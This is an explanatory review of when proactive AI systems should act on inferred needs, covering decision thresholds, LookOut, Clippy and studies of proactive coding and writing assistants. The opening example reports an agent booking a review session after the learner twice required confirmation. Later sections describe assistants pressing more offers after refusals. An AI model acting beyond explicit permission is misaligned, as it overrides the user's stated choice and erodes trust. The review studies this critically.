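# When an AI should act on inferred needs without being asked

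## What it means to act on an inferred need

A *proactive* computer system begins to help a person before anyone asks. It uses the person's behavior or bodily signals to infer something they want or require, called an *inferred need*, and then supplies it. For example, an insulin pump may change a dose when glucose drifts, and an email assistant may open the calendar when a message looks like an invitation.

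*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who connects a language-class app and a calendar to an AI agent, a program that can plan steps and operate other software. One day the app reports a unit on asking for directions. The agent books a review session in a free 15-minute slot the next evening, sets a reminder for ten minutes before it, and reports what it has done. But the learner had twice told the agent to get confirmation before adding any session or reminder. When the researchers showed people similar histories, trust in the agent dropped sharply after a single unapproved action, even though the result was correct.

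This booking illustrates most of the terms used for such systems. The agent acts when the probability of a need (or, in a device, the signal level) exceeds its *action threshold*, and here one notification was enough. If the learner already knew the phrases, the booking was a *false alarm*. If the learner had needed the practice and the agent had done nothing, that would have been a *miss*. Deleting the calendar entry is an *override*, a way for the person to stop, reverse or replace what the system does. If the learner had said at the start of term that the agent could book any review under 20 minutes, that would have been *advance permission*, which is consent to a class of later actions without having to approve each one.

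*Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes proactive systems from others by whether the system still has a choice to make. An alarm clock goes off without a request at that moment, but it isn't proactive, because its owner has already set both the time and the action. A proactive system has to estimate whether now is the right time to act, and it can also stay silent.

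The older name for this area is *mixed-initiative interaction*, in which either the person or the system can take the next step. Carbonell (1970) applied the term to teaching programs in *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. In his program SCHOLAR, both the student and the computer could ask and answer questions.

### Whether, when and how far

The agent can be wrong about the review session in three independent ways. The learner may not need it, may need it but be busy when the agent brings it up, or may need it and have time to talk about it but want a suggestion instead of a finished booking. So a designer has to ask whether the need is real, whether this is the right time to raise it, and how far the system should go. *PASK* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, makes the same division in its cost term, which penalizes help that is unnecessary, mistimed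 or misaligned.

The questions should be kept apart because they draw on different evidence. Fast typing suggests that a person is busy but reveals very little about whether they need help. Tang and colleagues therefore model need and urgency, interruptibility, and goals and preferences as separate unknowns. The questions also call for different responses. An AI that is unsure whether a person needs help has reason to ask or wait for more evidence, while one that is unsure about the timing has reason to do the work now and show it later. *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu's course slides on interaction design, gives an example from the messaging service Slack in which only the timing is in doubt. The sender clearly wants to send a message, but Slack points out that it is 2:30 in the morning for the recipient and offers to hold the message until the recipient's day begins.

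Permission differs from all of these. Tang and colleagues insist that a system must verify it and never infer it from behavior. In their model, a ledger records which objects, purposes and actions the person has authorized and when the authorization expires. Only a verified act of consent, change of scope or withdrawal can alter an entry. Nine accepted bookings are good evidence that a learner likes review sessions, but they don't authorize a tenth.

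### Intervention depth

*Intervention depth* is how far the system goes by itself. Oh and colleagues distinguish preparing material, suggesting it, and executing without further confirmation. It helps to split the middle step into suggestions, which leave the person to do the work, and requests for approval, which present a complete action that the system will carry out if the person agrees.

| Depth | What the agent does about the review session | What the learner still does | Nearest level of automation (1–10) |
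|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare material | Collects the phrases and finds a free slot, but shows nothing | Everything, unless the learner asks | 1 |
| Suggest | Mentions that a review would fit tomorrow evening | Decides, then books | 2–4 |
| Ask for approval | Shows the exact booking and waits | Answers yes or no | 5 |
| Carry out the action | Books it, and may report it | Notices, and reverses it if unwanted | 6–10 |

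The last column refers to the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper divides an automated system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For decisions and actions, the scale runs from 1, where the computer offers no help, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. "Prepare" is low in the table because an agent that has only prepared is still at level 1 for action, even though it may have almost completely automated gathering and analyzing information.

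At level 6, which several safety devices use, the computer announces what it is about to do and allows a limited time for a veto. Mutlu's example is the Apple Watch, which asks a wearer who seems to have fallen whether they are all right and calls emergency services after 60 seconds without a response. Treating silence as consent would be a poor rule for calendar bookings, but it makes sense here because an unconscious person cannot respond.

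The scale leaves out the first of the three questions. It applies only once a task exists, and grades how much of that task the machine takes over. An air traffic controller has to separate aircraft whether or not a computer helps, but nobody had asked the agent to arrange a review session. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) distinguishes *autonomy*, which is acting without supervision, from *proactivity*, which is deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. A coding agent that works all night on a bug its owner assigned is highly autonomous but not proactive. An agent can also be proactive without being autonomous, for example if it only mentions a bug nobody had asked about.

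Researchers disagree about whether an agent should act to the same depth on every task and for every person. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, worry that proactive assistants will take away people's autonomy, and they built an agent that must ask permission before executing any task. Oh and colleagues let the depth vary with the person and the task. For example, a programmer may be glad to have an agent edit test code unasked but insist on reviewing every change to the application, and may stop allowing the test edits after a run of errors. A rule of always asking permission is easier to check, but it interrupts people for trivial things and is useless when the person cannot reply in time.

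### False alarms, misses and rare needs

At most moments of the day, people have no need that a machine could usefully meet. This is a bigger reason that unrequested help is annoying than any weakness in the technology.

Suppose a need is present in 1% of moments, and a detector is right 95% of the time whether or not the need is there. In 10,000 moments, the person needs something in 100, and the detector catches 95 of these. The person needs nothing in the other 9,900, but the detector is wrong in 5% of them, which gives 495 false alarms. So 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

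This share of correct alarms is the *positive predictive value*. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Sensitivity* is the share of real needs that the detector identifies, *specificity* is the share of moments without a need in which it doesn't report one, and *prevalence* is how often the need occurs. In the example, the formula gives 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 0.16.

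Prevalence can outweigh the other two quantities. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. When 10% of the people tested are infected, 81.6% of positive results are correct, but when 0.05% are infected, only 2% of positive results are correct. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this type to 86 physicians and students, and at least 65% answered each one wrongly. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students.

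Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a proactive system. In the example, a program that never does anything is right 99% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the detector. Frequent checks add to the problem. If the detector checks once a minute through an eight-hour day, and each check counts as a separate moment, it will produce about 24 false alarms and fewer than five correct alerts. The true count would differ because real moments are not independent of each other, but a user would switch off a system that interrupted them far less often than this.

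A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the action threshold. Suppose the stricter detector errs in only 1% of the need-free moments but catches only 70 needs out of 100. It raises 99 false alarms instead of 495, and 41% of its alarms are correct, but it misses 30 needs instead of 5. Changing a given detector's threshold always trades false alarms against misses, and only better evidence about the person reduces both.

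Whether 16% is tolerable depends on what people or systems do in response to an alarm. Romero-Brufau and colleagues discuss scores that warn hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, which happens about 0.02 times per patient-day. If 20% of the warnings are correct, staff examine five patients to find one in trouble. They may well accept that when the trouble could be fatal and the examination is short, but too many warnings produce alarm fatigue. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) reports the same problem in cars. Because collisions are rare, even a sensitive detector with few errors gives mostly false warnings, which drivers dislike. Mutlu gives an example where errors do little harm, the gray text that Gmail offers to complete a sentence. If the guess is wrong, the writer just keeps typing. The same error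 rate would be intolerable in an agent that sent the email. LookOut, Microsoft's 1999 email assistant, weighed the consequences of right and wrong guesses to set a probability above which helping was worthwhile.

### Inferring a state and inferring a wish

This arithmetic depends on somebody being able to find out afterwards whether the need was there. That is a reasonable assumption for some needs. A glucose sensor estimates a quantity that doesn't depend on what the wearer thinks, and a drop of blood gives an independent check. The sensor also measures the result of acting on the estimate. If a pump cuts the insulin because glucose is falling, the next readings show whether the fall stopped. This is a *closed loop*, in which the system measures a state, acts on it and measures again, with no person deciding at each step. The state alone doesn't determine the need, since someone has to choose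 the range in which glucose should stay, but doctor and patient can settle that in advance so that the pump doesn't have to infer it.

A wish is harder to check. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, recall a long-standing finding from research on search that people often cannot state what they are looking for and revise their goals as they go. So when an agent infers that someone wants a meeting, that person may not have decided yet, and the inference may be neither right nor wrong.

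The person's reaction is also weak evidence of a need. Someone who dismisses an offer may not want the thing, may be busy, or may object to a machine proposing it. Someone who accepts may do so because agreeing takes less effort than refusing. Acting also influences the behavior used to judge whether the need existed. People tend to attend a meeting once it is on their calendar, so their attendance does not show that they wanted it beforehand.

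Misses are the hardest errors to count. A sensor's record shows a missed episode of low glucose, but nothing records that a learner would have liked a review session that no agent proposed. Without that information, researchers can't calculate the agent's sensitivity or the prevalence of such wishes. It helps to stop people at chosen moments and ask what they would want, though the question itself may prompt the wish.

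Many systems fall between these extremes. A wristband measures heart rate well enough, but concluding that the wearer is stressed requires interpretation. Even with a good sensor, the idea that the wearer would welcome a breathing exercise at that moment is a guess. The accuracy of the original measurement makes this guess seem more reliable than it is.

### When help displaces judgment

Help displaces a person's judgment when the system settles a question the person would have wanted to decide, or weakens their ability to decide it. *Displaced judgment* and false alarms are different failures, and either can occur without the other. A wrong gray-text suggestion in an email is a false alarm, but it decides nothing for the writer. The booked review session was useful and well timed, but it settled how the learner would spend part of an evening, which the learner had explicitly said they wanted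 to decide themselves.

The definition depends on what the person would have wanted to decide, so it does not make every unrequested act wrong. Few people with diabetes want to approve each small change of dose during the night. Someone who permits those changes in advance has exercised judgment about them once, at a time they chose. But what a person wants to decide is itself a wish, and it is as hard to check as other wishes. An explicit instruction, like the learner's, is the best evidence of it. Without one, a designer has to guess, and should lean towards leaving a question open when reasonable people would answer it differently.

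Kaur and colleagues warn that a poorly grounded intervention may steer people away from their own goals. The depth of the intervention matters, but it is an unreliable guide to this risk. An agent that only makes suggestions can still do this harm if it always puts one option first, or raises some goals and never others. Letting people override the agent only partly solves the problem, because they have to notice the action, understand it and think it worth undoing.

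The second half of the definition concerns effects over months. A learner whose agent always chooses when and what to practice may become worse at judging what needs practice. No single session would show this, and the learner might approve of every one. Finding out would require removing the agent for a while and seeing how well the learner plans alone.

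## Microsoft's LookOut and the probability at which help pays

LookOut was a late-1990s research program that ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar application. It looked for messages that would make the reader want to schedule something and offered to do the calendar work. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz used LookOut to show how a designer can use the value of right and wrong guesses to set the probability at which a program should act. The paper offers a method but no trial comparing people who used LookOut with people who didn't.

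### From an email to an offer

When the user opened a message, LookOut used the header, subject and body to estimate the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or make an appointment. It made this estimate with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learns a weight for each feature of a text and adds the weights up. The team trained it on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and about 500 that didn't.

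The program compared this probability with two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. Between the two it asked whether the user wanted help, and above the upper one it acted without asking.

When LookOut went ahead, it first worked out a date and time. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It could also interpret vaguer phrases, such as "grab lunch". It then opened the calendar, filled in an appointment and showed it to the user to correct and save. Because the user still had to save the entry, even LookOut's most autonomous action was closer to a request for approval than to a finished booking. If LookOut acted by mistake, the user could close the unwanted window.

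Many messages don't give a precise time. If a colleague suggested meeting "next week", LookOut displayed that week in the calendar instead of picking a day, and left the rest to the user. One of Horvitz's design principles is that an uncertain system should do less but do it correctly, since a wrong appointment takes more work to undo than a week view takes to refine.

Horvitz treated timing as a separate problem. To find out when an offer would be welcome, the researchers recorded how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service themselves. The delay grew with message length along an S-shaped curve. One user's sample covered messages up to about 2,500 bytes and delays up to about ten seconds. LookOut used a default curve from these studies to decide how long to wait. It could also fit a curve to an individual user's habits or wait a fixed time the user chose.

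In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked its questions aloud and listened for the answer. "Sure" or "do it" started the scheduling, and "nah" or "go away" dismissed the character. It waited longer for an answer when the user was more likely to need help, or when it heard the user say "hmmm". If the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut therefore treated silence as a no, whereas a watch that detects a fall calls an ambulance if the wearer doesn't respond.

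Users could also keep LookOut from acting by putting it in manual mode. A red check mark on its icon could then show when it would have acted, and hovering over the icon brought up a summary of the intended action. A cautious user could watch the check mark for a week and get a fair idea of how often the program was right about their own mail, without being interrupted.

### Deriving the threshold

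Let G mean that the user wants to schedule something, and let p be the probability of G given the evidence in the message. The system can act (A) or not (¬A), and the user either has the goal (G) or doesn't (¬G), so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. For example, u(A,¬G) is the utility of acting when the user doesn't want to schedule anything.

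The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

eu(A) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Plotted against p, both are straight lines. They cross at the threshold p*, where acting and not acting are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] ÷ {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

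The first difference in the formula is the harm of a false alarm, compared with leaving the user alone. The second is the benefit of helping when the user wants help, compared with a miss. So p* is the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit, and it depends only on their ratio. If a false alarm does as much harm as correct help does good, the system should act when the probability that the user wants help is above 0.5. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.8.

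Here is an example with invented values, including a row for asking that comes in below:

| | User wants to schedule (G) | User doesn't (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Act (A) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask (D, for dialog) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing (¬A) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If we leave out the option of asking for now, a false alarm lowers utility by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and correct help raises it by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The threshold probability is therefore 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5.

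If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window might be as bad as any outcome on the scale, with u(A,¬G) falling to 0. A false alarm then reduces utility by 0.8, and p* rises to 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57. Horvitz also describes changes that lower this threshold. A rushed user loses more when the system fails to help. If that lowers u(¬A,G) from 0.4 to 0.2 and the other values stay as in the table, p* falls to about 0.43. A larger screen lowers p* because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is looking at.

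Asking adds a third line to the graph. A question to someone who doesn't want to schedule anything is a smaller nuisance than an unwanted calendar, so u(D,¬G) is higher than u(A,¬G). But a question to someone who does want to schedule costs them an extra step, so u(D,G) is a little lower than u(A,G). The same algebra gives a threshold for each pair of neighboring choices, again with the values in the table:

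- *From doing nothing to asking:* (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ [(0.8 − 0.6) + (0.9 − 0.4)] = 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29
- *From asking to acting:* (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ [(0.6 − 0.2) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.80

When the probability that the user wants help is 0.6, doing nothing is worth 0.56, acting is worth 0.68 and asking is worth 0.78, so the system asks. Without the option of asking, it would open the calendar. Asking replaces acting in some cases and doing nothing in others. It is most useful near 0.5, where acting and doing nothing are each worth only 0.6. If asking were worth less than 0.6 at that probability, the system should never ask.

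Questions interrupt people too. If deep concentration lowers u(A,¬G) to 0 and u(D,¬G) from 0.6 to 0.4, the system asks only above a probability of 0.44. It still acts above 0.80, because the utilities of acting and asking when the user doesn't want help have fallen by the same amount.

If its probabilities are accurate, a system that acts only above the 0.80 threshold will be right at least 80% of the time when it acts. With the values in the table, an alarm from the detector for rare needs, which has only a 16% chance of being correct, would not justify even asking the user a question.

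### The Office Assistant shipped without the threshold

Horvitz's group had put a threshold for offering help into an earlier prototype. Microsoft then sold a product based on that research without the threshold.

The research was the Lumiere project, which began in 1993 and which Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe in *The Lumière Project*. It started with experts in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program, standing in for the software. They sat in a separate room, watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. Bad advice set users back, because they took it seriously and started trying out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed correctly, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice,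 they offered less advice and began to phrase it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

The prototype for Excel replaced the experts with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by probabilities, which covered about 40 problems. Its evidence included searching through menus, undoing an action, and pausing after a burst of activity. It estimated what help the user might need, and separately how likely the user was to want any help then. When that probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with suggestions and a slider for changing the threshold. In one demonstration, the window appeared after a user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed, and the offer didn't return until the most likely topics had changed.

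The Office Assistant came out in January 1997 with Office 97, and its default character was the animated paperclip known as Clippy. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it covered far more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application, but with shallower models. It kept no lasting profile of the user and didn't account for their skill. It used only a few recent actions, and analyzed them separately from the words in a user's question. It also left out the part that decided when to offer help, and ran its Bayesian inference only when the user asked.

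Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, a web page on the research, that the unrequested tips came from a separate, fairly simple rule-based system that the Office team added to bring the character forward. The researchers had worried that the system would distract people.

The best-known rule made the paperclip offer help with writing a letter when someone typed "Dear", a name and a return. Steven Sinofsky, then a manager on Office, calls this trigger the feature's real mistake in *042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown*, from his memoir Hardcore Software. Anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated wizard whose options mostly went unused.

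The rule was probably right that people were writing letters. But most people who type "Dear" already know how to write one, so the greeting is weak evidence that they need help. A correct offer also had little benefit, which raises the threshold for making one. If the wizard's benefit to someone who wanted it was 0.1 and the interruption's harm to everyone else was 0.3, the paperclip should have appeared only when the probability of wanting help was above 0.75.

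Users had other complaints. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whom Microsoft consulted, recalls in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that the paperclip kept offering to help with letters however often a person had refused, and never learned anyone's name or preferences. The Forbes ASAP column *Feature Creature* (1998) blamed Word for presuming to know what people wanted to do and then telling them how to do it. That complaint is closer to one about software displacing the user's judgment than to one about false alarms, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't have fixed it. Luke Swartz's thesis *Why People Hate the Paperclip* (2003) found that people's reactions also depended on the character's appearance, its manners and the labels they attached to it.

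Sinofsky and the researchers still disagree about the cause. According to the memoir, one of the researchers told *The Economist* that the product had used too little of their technology. Sinofsky replies that the work was as much theirs as the Office team's, and that the AI of the day was inadequate for a product with so many commands. Microsoft never sold a version with the Bayesian threshold, so there is no direct test of either view. Nass offers a small piece of evidence that timing wasn't the whole problem. In a redesigned version, the paperclip asked whether its help had been useful and, if not, encouraged the user to send Microsoft an angry email. All 25 people who saw it liked it, although its help was no better. But this was their first reaction to a joke, and it doesn't show how they would have felt after a month.

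### What interruptions cost

The formula requires a figure for the harm of an unwanted interruption. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, tried to measure that harm in ordinary work. They recorded the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks, 2,267 hours in all. After an alert about new email, people took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the applications they had left. Those who had responded to the alert within 15 seconds then took another 16 and a half minutes to get back to where they had been in the task. After 27% of alerts, people went more than two hours without returning to the windows they had just been using.

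These times overstate the loss, because people did other useful work in between, and the study had no comparison period without alerts. LookOut also made its offers while the user was already reading email, which is a better time to interrupt than during work on a spreadsheet. But the figures show why even a small annoyance can waste a lot of time on average. If one unwanted window in a hundred set off a 26-minute diversion, the average loss would be about 16 seconds per window. LookOut may not have saved much more than that when it was right, since it replaced a few clicks and some typing.

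Lost time and errors are unreliable measures of the harm interruptions do. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, answered emails in the role of a personnel manager. In some rounds a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. Not counting the interruptions themselves, people finished the interrupted rounds in about 20.5 minutes and the uninterrupted rounds in 22.8. When interrupted, they wrote somewhat shorter messages and made no more errors. But their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their ratings of frustration and effort rose too.

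People may also want to be interrupted. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, asked 20 employees to turn off email notifications for a week. The share of time they spent in their main work applications hardly changed. Twelve of them opened Outlook less often, but the other eight opened it more often, apparently to check for new messages. Of the 18 who answered a survey afterwards, 17 wanted the notifications back. This doesn't justify the paperclip's interruptions, because an email alert tells users about something new and a tip about letter writing doesn't. But it does suggest that a system that assumes interruptions bother all users equally would be wrong about many of them.

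### Whose utilities, and whose probabilities?

LookOut came with default utilities, and the paper doesn't explain how Horvitz chose them. Users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that a directly chosen threshold still implies a view about utilities. Someone who sets the action threshold at 0.8 implicitly treats the harm of a false alarm as four times the benefit of correct help, each measured against the next best choice.

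Few people could say whether an unwanted calendar window should have a utility of 0.2 or 0.3, but this imprecision often doesn't change the decision. In the example without dialog, halving the benefit of correct help moves the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.67. If the probability that the user wants help is 0.9 or 0.1, the decision is the same with either threshold. Inaccurate utilities can change the decision when the probability is in the middle of the range, but there the system can ask the user.

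*BusyBody*, a later program by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, relied on users themselves to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. During a training phase, it occasionally asked people how interruptible they were, and learned to predict the answer from their activity. The estimates therefore differed from person to person and varied through the day, but collecting the answers required some extra interruptions.

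The probabilities are a bigger worry. The threshold makes sense only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the messages with an estimate of 0.7 lead the user to schedule something. The paper reports no test of this, and there is reason to doubt it. Half of the training messages called for the calendar, but the share in a real inbox is probably much lower.

Suppose one in ten messages in a real inbox calls for the calendar. A classifier trained on an even mix of messages that do and don't may give a message a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. In the real inbox, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. The system would be about to open the calendar when it had barely enough evidence to ask the user. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) provides a known remedy, a theorem on how to change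 the proportion of negative examples in a training set when some errors are worse than others.

Horvitz's solution was to have LookOut keep learning from the user's mail. It counted a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading it. With enough of these examples, the classifier could learn what share of the user's messages really called for scheduling. Scheduling suits this method unusually well, because a user whom LookOut fails to help will often open the calendar by hand, which records the miss. Some labels will still be wrong, because people also arrange meetings by phone and open the calendar for other reasons.

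Letting users set the threshold is more robust. They can move a slider until the interruptions become tolerable, which works as long as messages with higher scores are more likely to be relevant, even if the scores aren't true probabilities. But people notice every false alarm and few of the misses, so they may turn the help down too far. Some later systems adjust the threshold for users by learning from which offers they accept.

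### Annoyance that builds up

LookOut's rule considers each message separately. For a message with a probability of 0.30, just above the threshold for asking, a question is worth 0.69 and silence 0.68, so the system asks. If 20 such messages arrive in a day, it asks 20 times, and about 14 of the questions are unwanted. Under the rule, the total gain is 0.2. But if one unwanted question makes the next even 0.02 more annoying, the threshold rises above 0.30 and the system should stop asking about these messages.

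Horvitz's paper partly addresses repeated refusals. Its principles include remembering recent interactions and limiting the harm from bad guesses, and its utilities can change with the situation. A designer could therefore lower u(D,¬G), the utility of asking when the user doesn't have the goal, after every refusal. But the paper only works through changes in the user's attention, available screen space and hurry, and has no term for how often the user has already refused. The Lumiere prototype came closer, since it withheld an ignored offer until the likely topics changed.

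A refusal should lower p, because it is evidence that the person doesn't want this kind of help, and raise the threshold for asking, because it makes the next question more irritating. With the values in the table, if each refusal lowered the value of an unwanted question by 0.05, four refusals would raise the threshold from 0.29 to 0.44. The paperclip's offer to help with a letter didn't take earlier refusals into account, so typing "Dear" triggered it just as easily however often the user had declined.

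## Coding and writing assistants that offer help unprompted

Microsoft's paperclip based its offers of help on a user's last few actions. An assistant built on a large language model can read the user's whole program or essay, so its offers are more likely to be relevant, but timing them well is still hard. Since 2024, researchers have tested such assistants with programmers and writers, and the companies behind two popular coding tools have described how they decide which suggestions to hold back.

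### More output, more disruption

In *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave 65 students Python tasks in a web-based code editor. Each student worked for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, which answered only when asked, and for 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The basic version listed three suggestions as one-line summaries that the student could expand. It offered them when the student had not typed for five seconds, but at most once every 20 seconds, and it responded immediately when a program produced an error. The second version could also preview a suggestion as a change to the student's own code. The third waited only five seconds between offers and showed five suggestions at a time.

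| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with chat | Share of students who preferred it to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

The persistent version raised output about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of its users wanted it, which a company measuring only finished work would have missed.

The proactive assistants could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant couldn't, so some of the gain may come from that extra information rather than from the unrequested offers. One student preferred the proactive version because it could see their code. The researchers also removed some of the persistent version's instructions about what to suggest, so the frequency of its suggestions may not be the only thing that put people off.

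*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of initiative better, because it used the same language model and general instructions throughout. Eighteen computer science students each did three programming tasks, using a different version of an assistant for each. The first version only responded to requests. The second sent messages and edited the code unprompted. The third, called Codellaborator, did the same but showed what it was doing with a moving cursor and a status bubble, and could attach a conversation to a particular line of code.

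Students took 34.5 seconds on average to make sense of each response from the request-only version, compared with 19 or 20 seconds for the two proactive versions. The tasks still took about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions. On a seven-point scale of disruption, students gave the request-only version 1.6, the unprompted version 4.6 and Codellaborator 3.8. Pu and colleagues conclude that Codellaborator's visible cursor and local conversations reduced disruption, though the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 was not statistically significant.

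### Which moments work

Two later studies followed people doing their own work. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, had 15 professional developers use a proactive assistant in a JetBrains code editor for five days. The assistant made 229 offers to improve the quality of their code. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor that made 1,100 offers of ideas, evidence or criticism over a week while they wrote whatever they liked.

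| What the person had just done | Share of offers taken up | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted several lines of code | 73% | Pu and colleagues |
| Written a comment in the code | 69% | Pu and colleagues |
| Run the program | 67% | Pu and colleagues |
| Selected some text and waited | 65% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Committed code (saved a finished set of changes) | 52% | Kuo and colleagues |
| Given the AI an unclear instruction | 46% | Kuo and colleagues |
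| Finished a sentence | 44% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Paused while writing | 36% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Declined an edit by the AI | 31% | Kuo and colleagues |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies defined uptake differently. Zhang and colleagues, like Kuo and colleagues, counted an offer as taken up if the person opened it, while Pu and colleagues required a reply or some use of the help. Even so, people generally took up offers more often when they had just finished something. Of the 398 offers that Pu and colleagues recorded, students took up 53%, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Many of the disruptions came while students were writing code they had already planned, and few came during debugging.

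Pauses are a poor signal that a user may want help. The Lumiere prototype counted a pause after a burst of activity as such a signal, but students in Pu and colleagues' study said that when they stopped for a long time they were usually thinking, and preferred to ask for help after they had failed to solve the problem themselves. Comments were also unreliable. Students took up most of the offers that followed a comment, but some wrote comments as notes to themselves and didn't expect the assistant to act on them.

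The worst trigger in the table was a developer declining an edit. The JetBrains assistant treated this as a sign of an unmet need and offered more help. Developers dismissed 62% of these offers, and one compared them to advertising. Like the paperclip, the assistant failed to treat a refusal as a reason to hold back.

Writers in Zhang and colleagues' study ignored 58% of offers and still rated their satisfaction at 8.2 out of 10. Each offer first appeared as a small tag in the margin, which faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. As with Gmail's gray text, ignoring a wrong offer took almost no effort. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the offers improved the writing. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) reports an experiment in which help timed by the system made writing significantly more expressive. Most other measures, including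 workload, did not differ significantly, and participants had trouble with the timing and their sense of control.

### What people asked to control

No single default would have suited all the users in these studies. The students in Chen and colleagues' study wanted to be able to turn offers of help off or change how often they came, much as users of the Lumiere prototype could with its slider. In Kuo and colleagues' study, one professional preferred to use a keyboard shortcut to request help, while another wanted the assistant to open a chat without asking whenever an edit had failed. Pu and colleagues found a similar split over debugging, where some students welcomed help after an error and others feared that the assistant would add new errors.

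Zhang and colleagues let writers design their own assistants, called "partners". For each partner, the writer described a role, chose which of three kinds of event could trigger it, and stated a condition in ordinary language. For example, an "evidence partner" could offer support after a pause, but only if the text made a claim that needed an example. At each trigger, a language model checked the conditions and picked two partners, one or none. The writers made 54 partners and allowed 31 of them to respond to all three kinds of event. They mostly relied on the conditions, rather than the triggers, to specify when they wanted help.

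This is close to advance permission for a class of interruptions. It works only as far as people can foresee their needs, and writers used 35 of the 54 partners in just one session. One writer also remembered a moment when a partner should have appeared but didn't.

Some resistance to unrequested help may have little to do with settings. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports two experiments in which people responded to written scenarios about AI help. Participants found unrequested help more threatening to their self-image than requested help, and were less willing to accept it. Even an accurate offer can imply that the person isn't competent. But these participants were only imagining the help, and most of Chen and colleagues' students liked actual unrequested help when it came at a moderate rate.

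### Deciding whether to show a suggestion

Code completion, which proposes the next few words or lines in gray text, needs a stricter rule than a chat assistant because it can interrupt at every keystroke. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that in 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, scored each possible suggestion and hid those below 15%. Copilot calculated the score with logistic regression, which adds up weighted pieces of evidence and converts the total into a probability. Its 11 features included the programming language, the characters just before the cursor, and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so a recent refusal could count against the next one. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

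Jackson and colleagues worked on Cursor, a rival code editor, and wanted the model that writes the suggestions to learn when to show nothing. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

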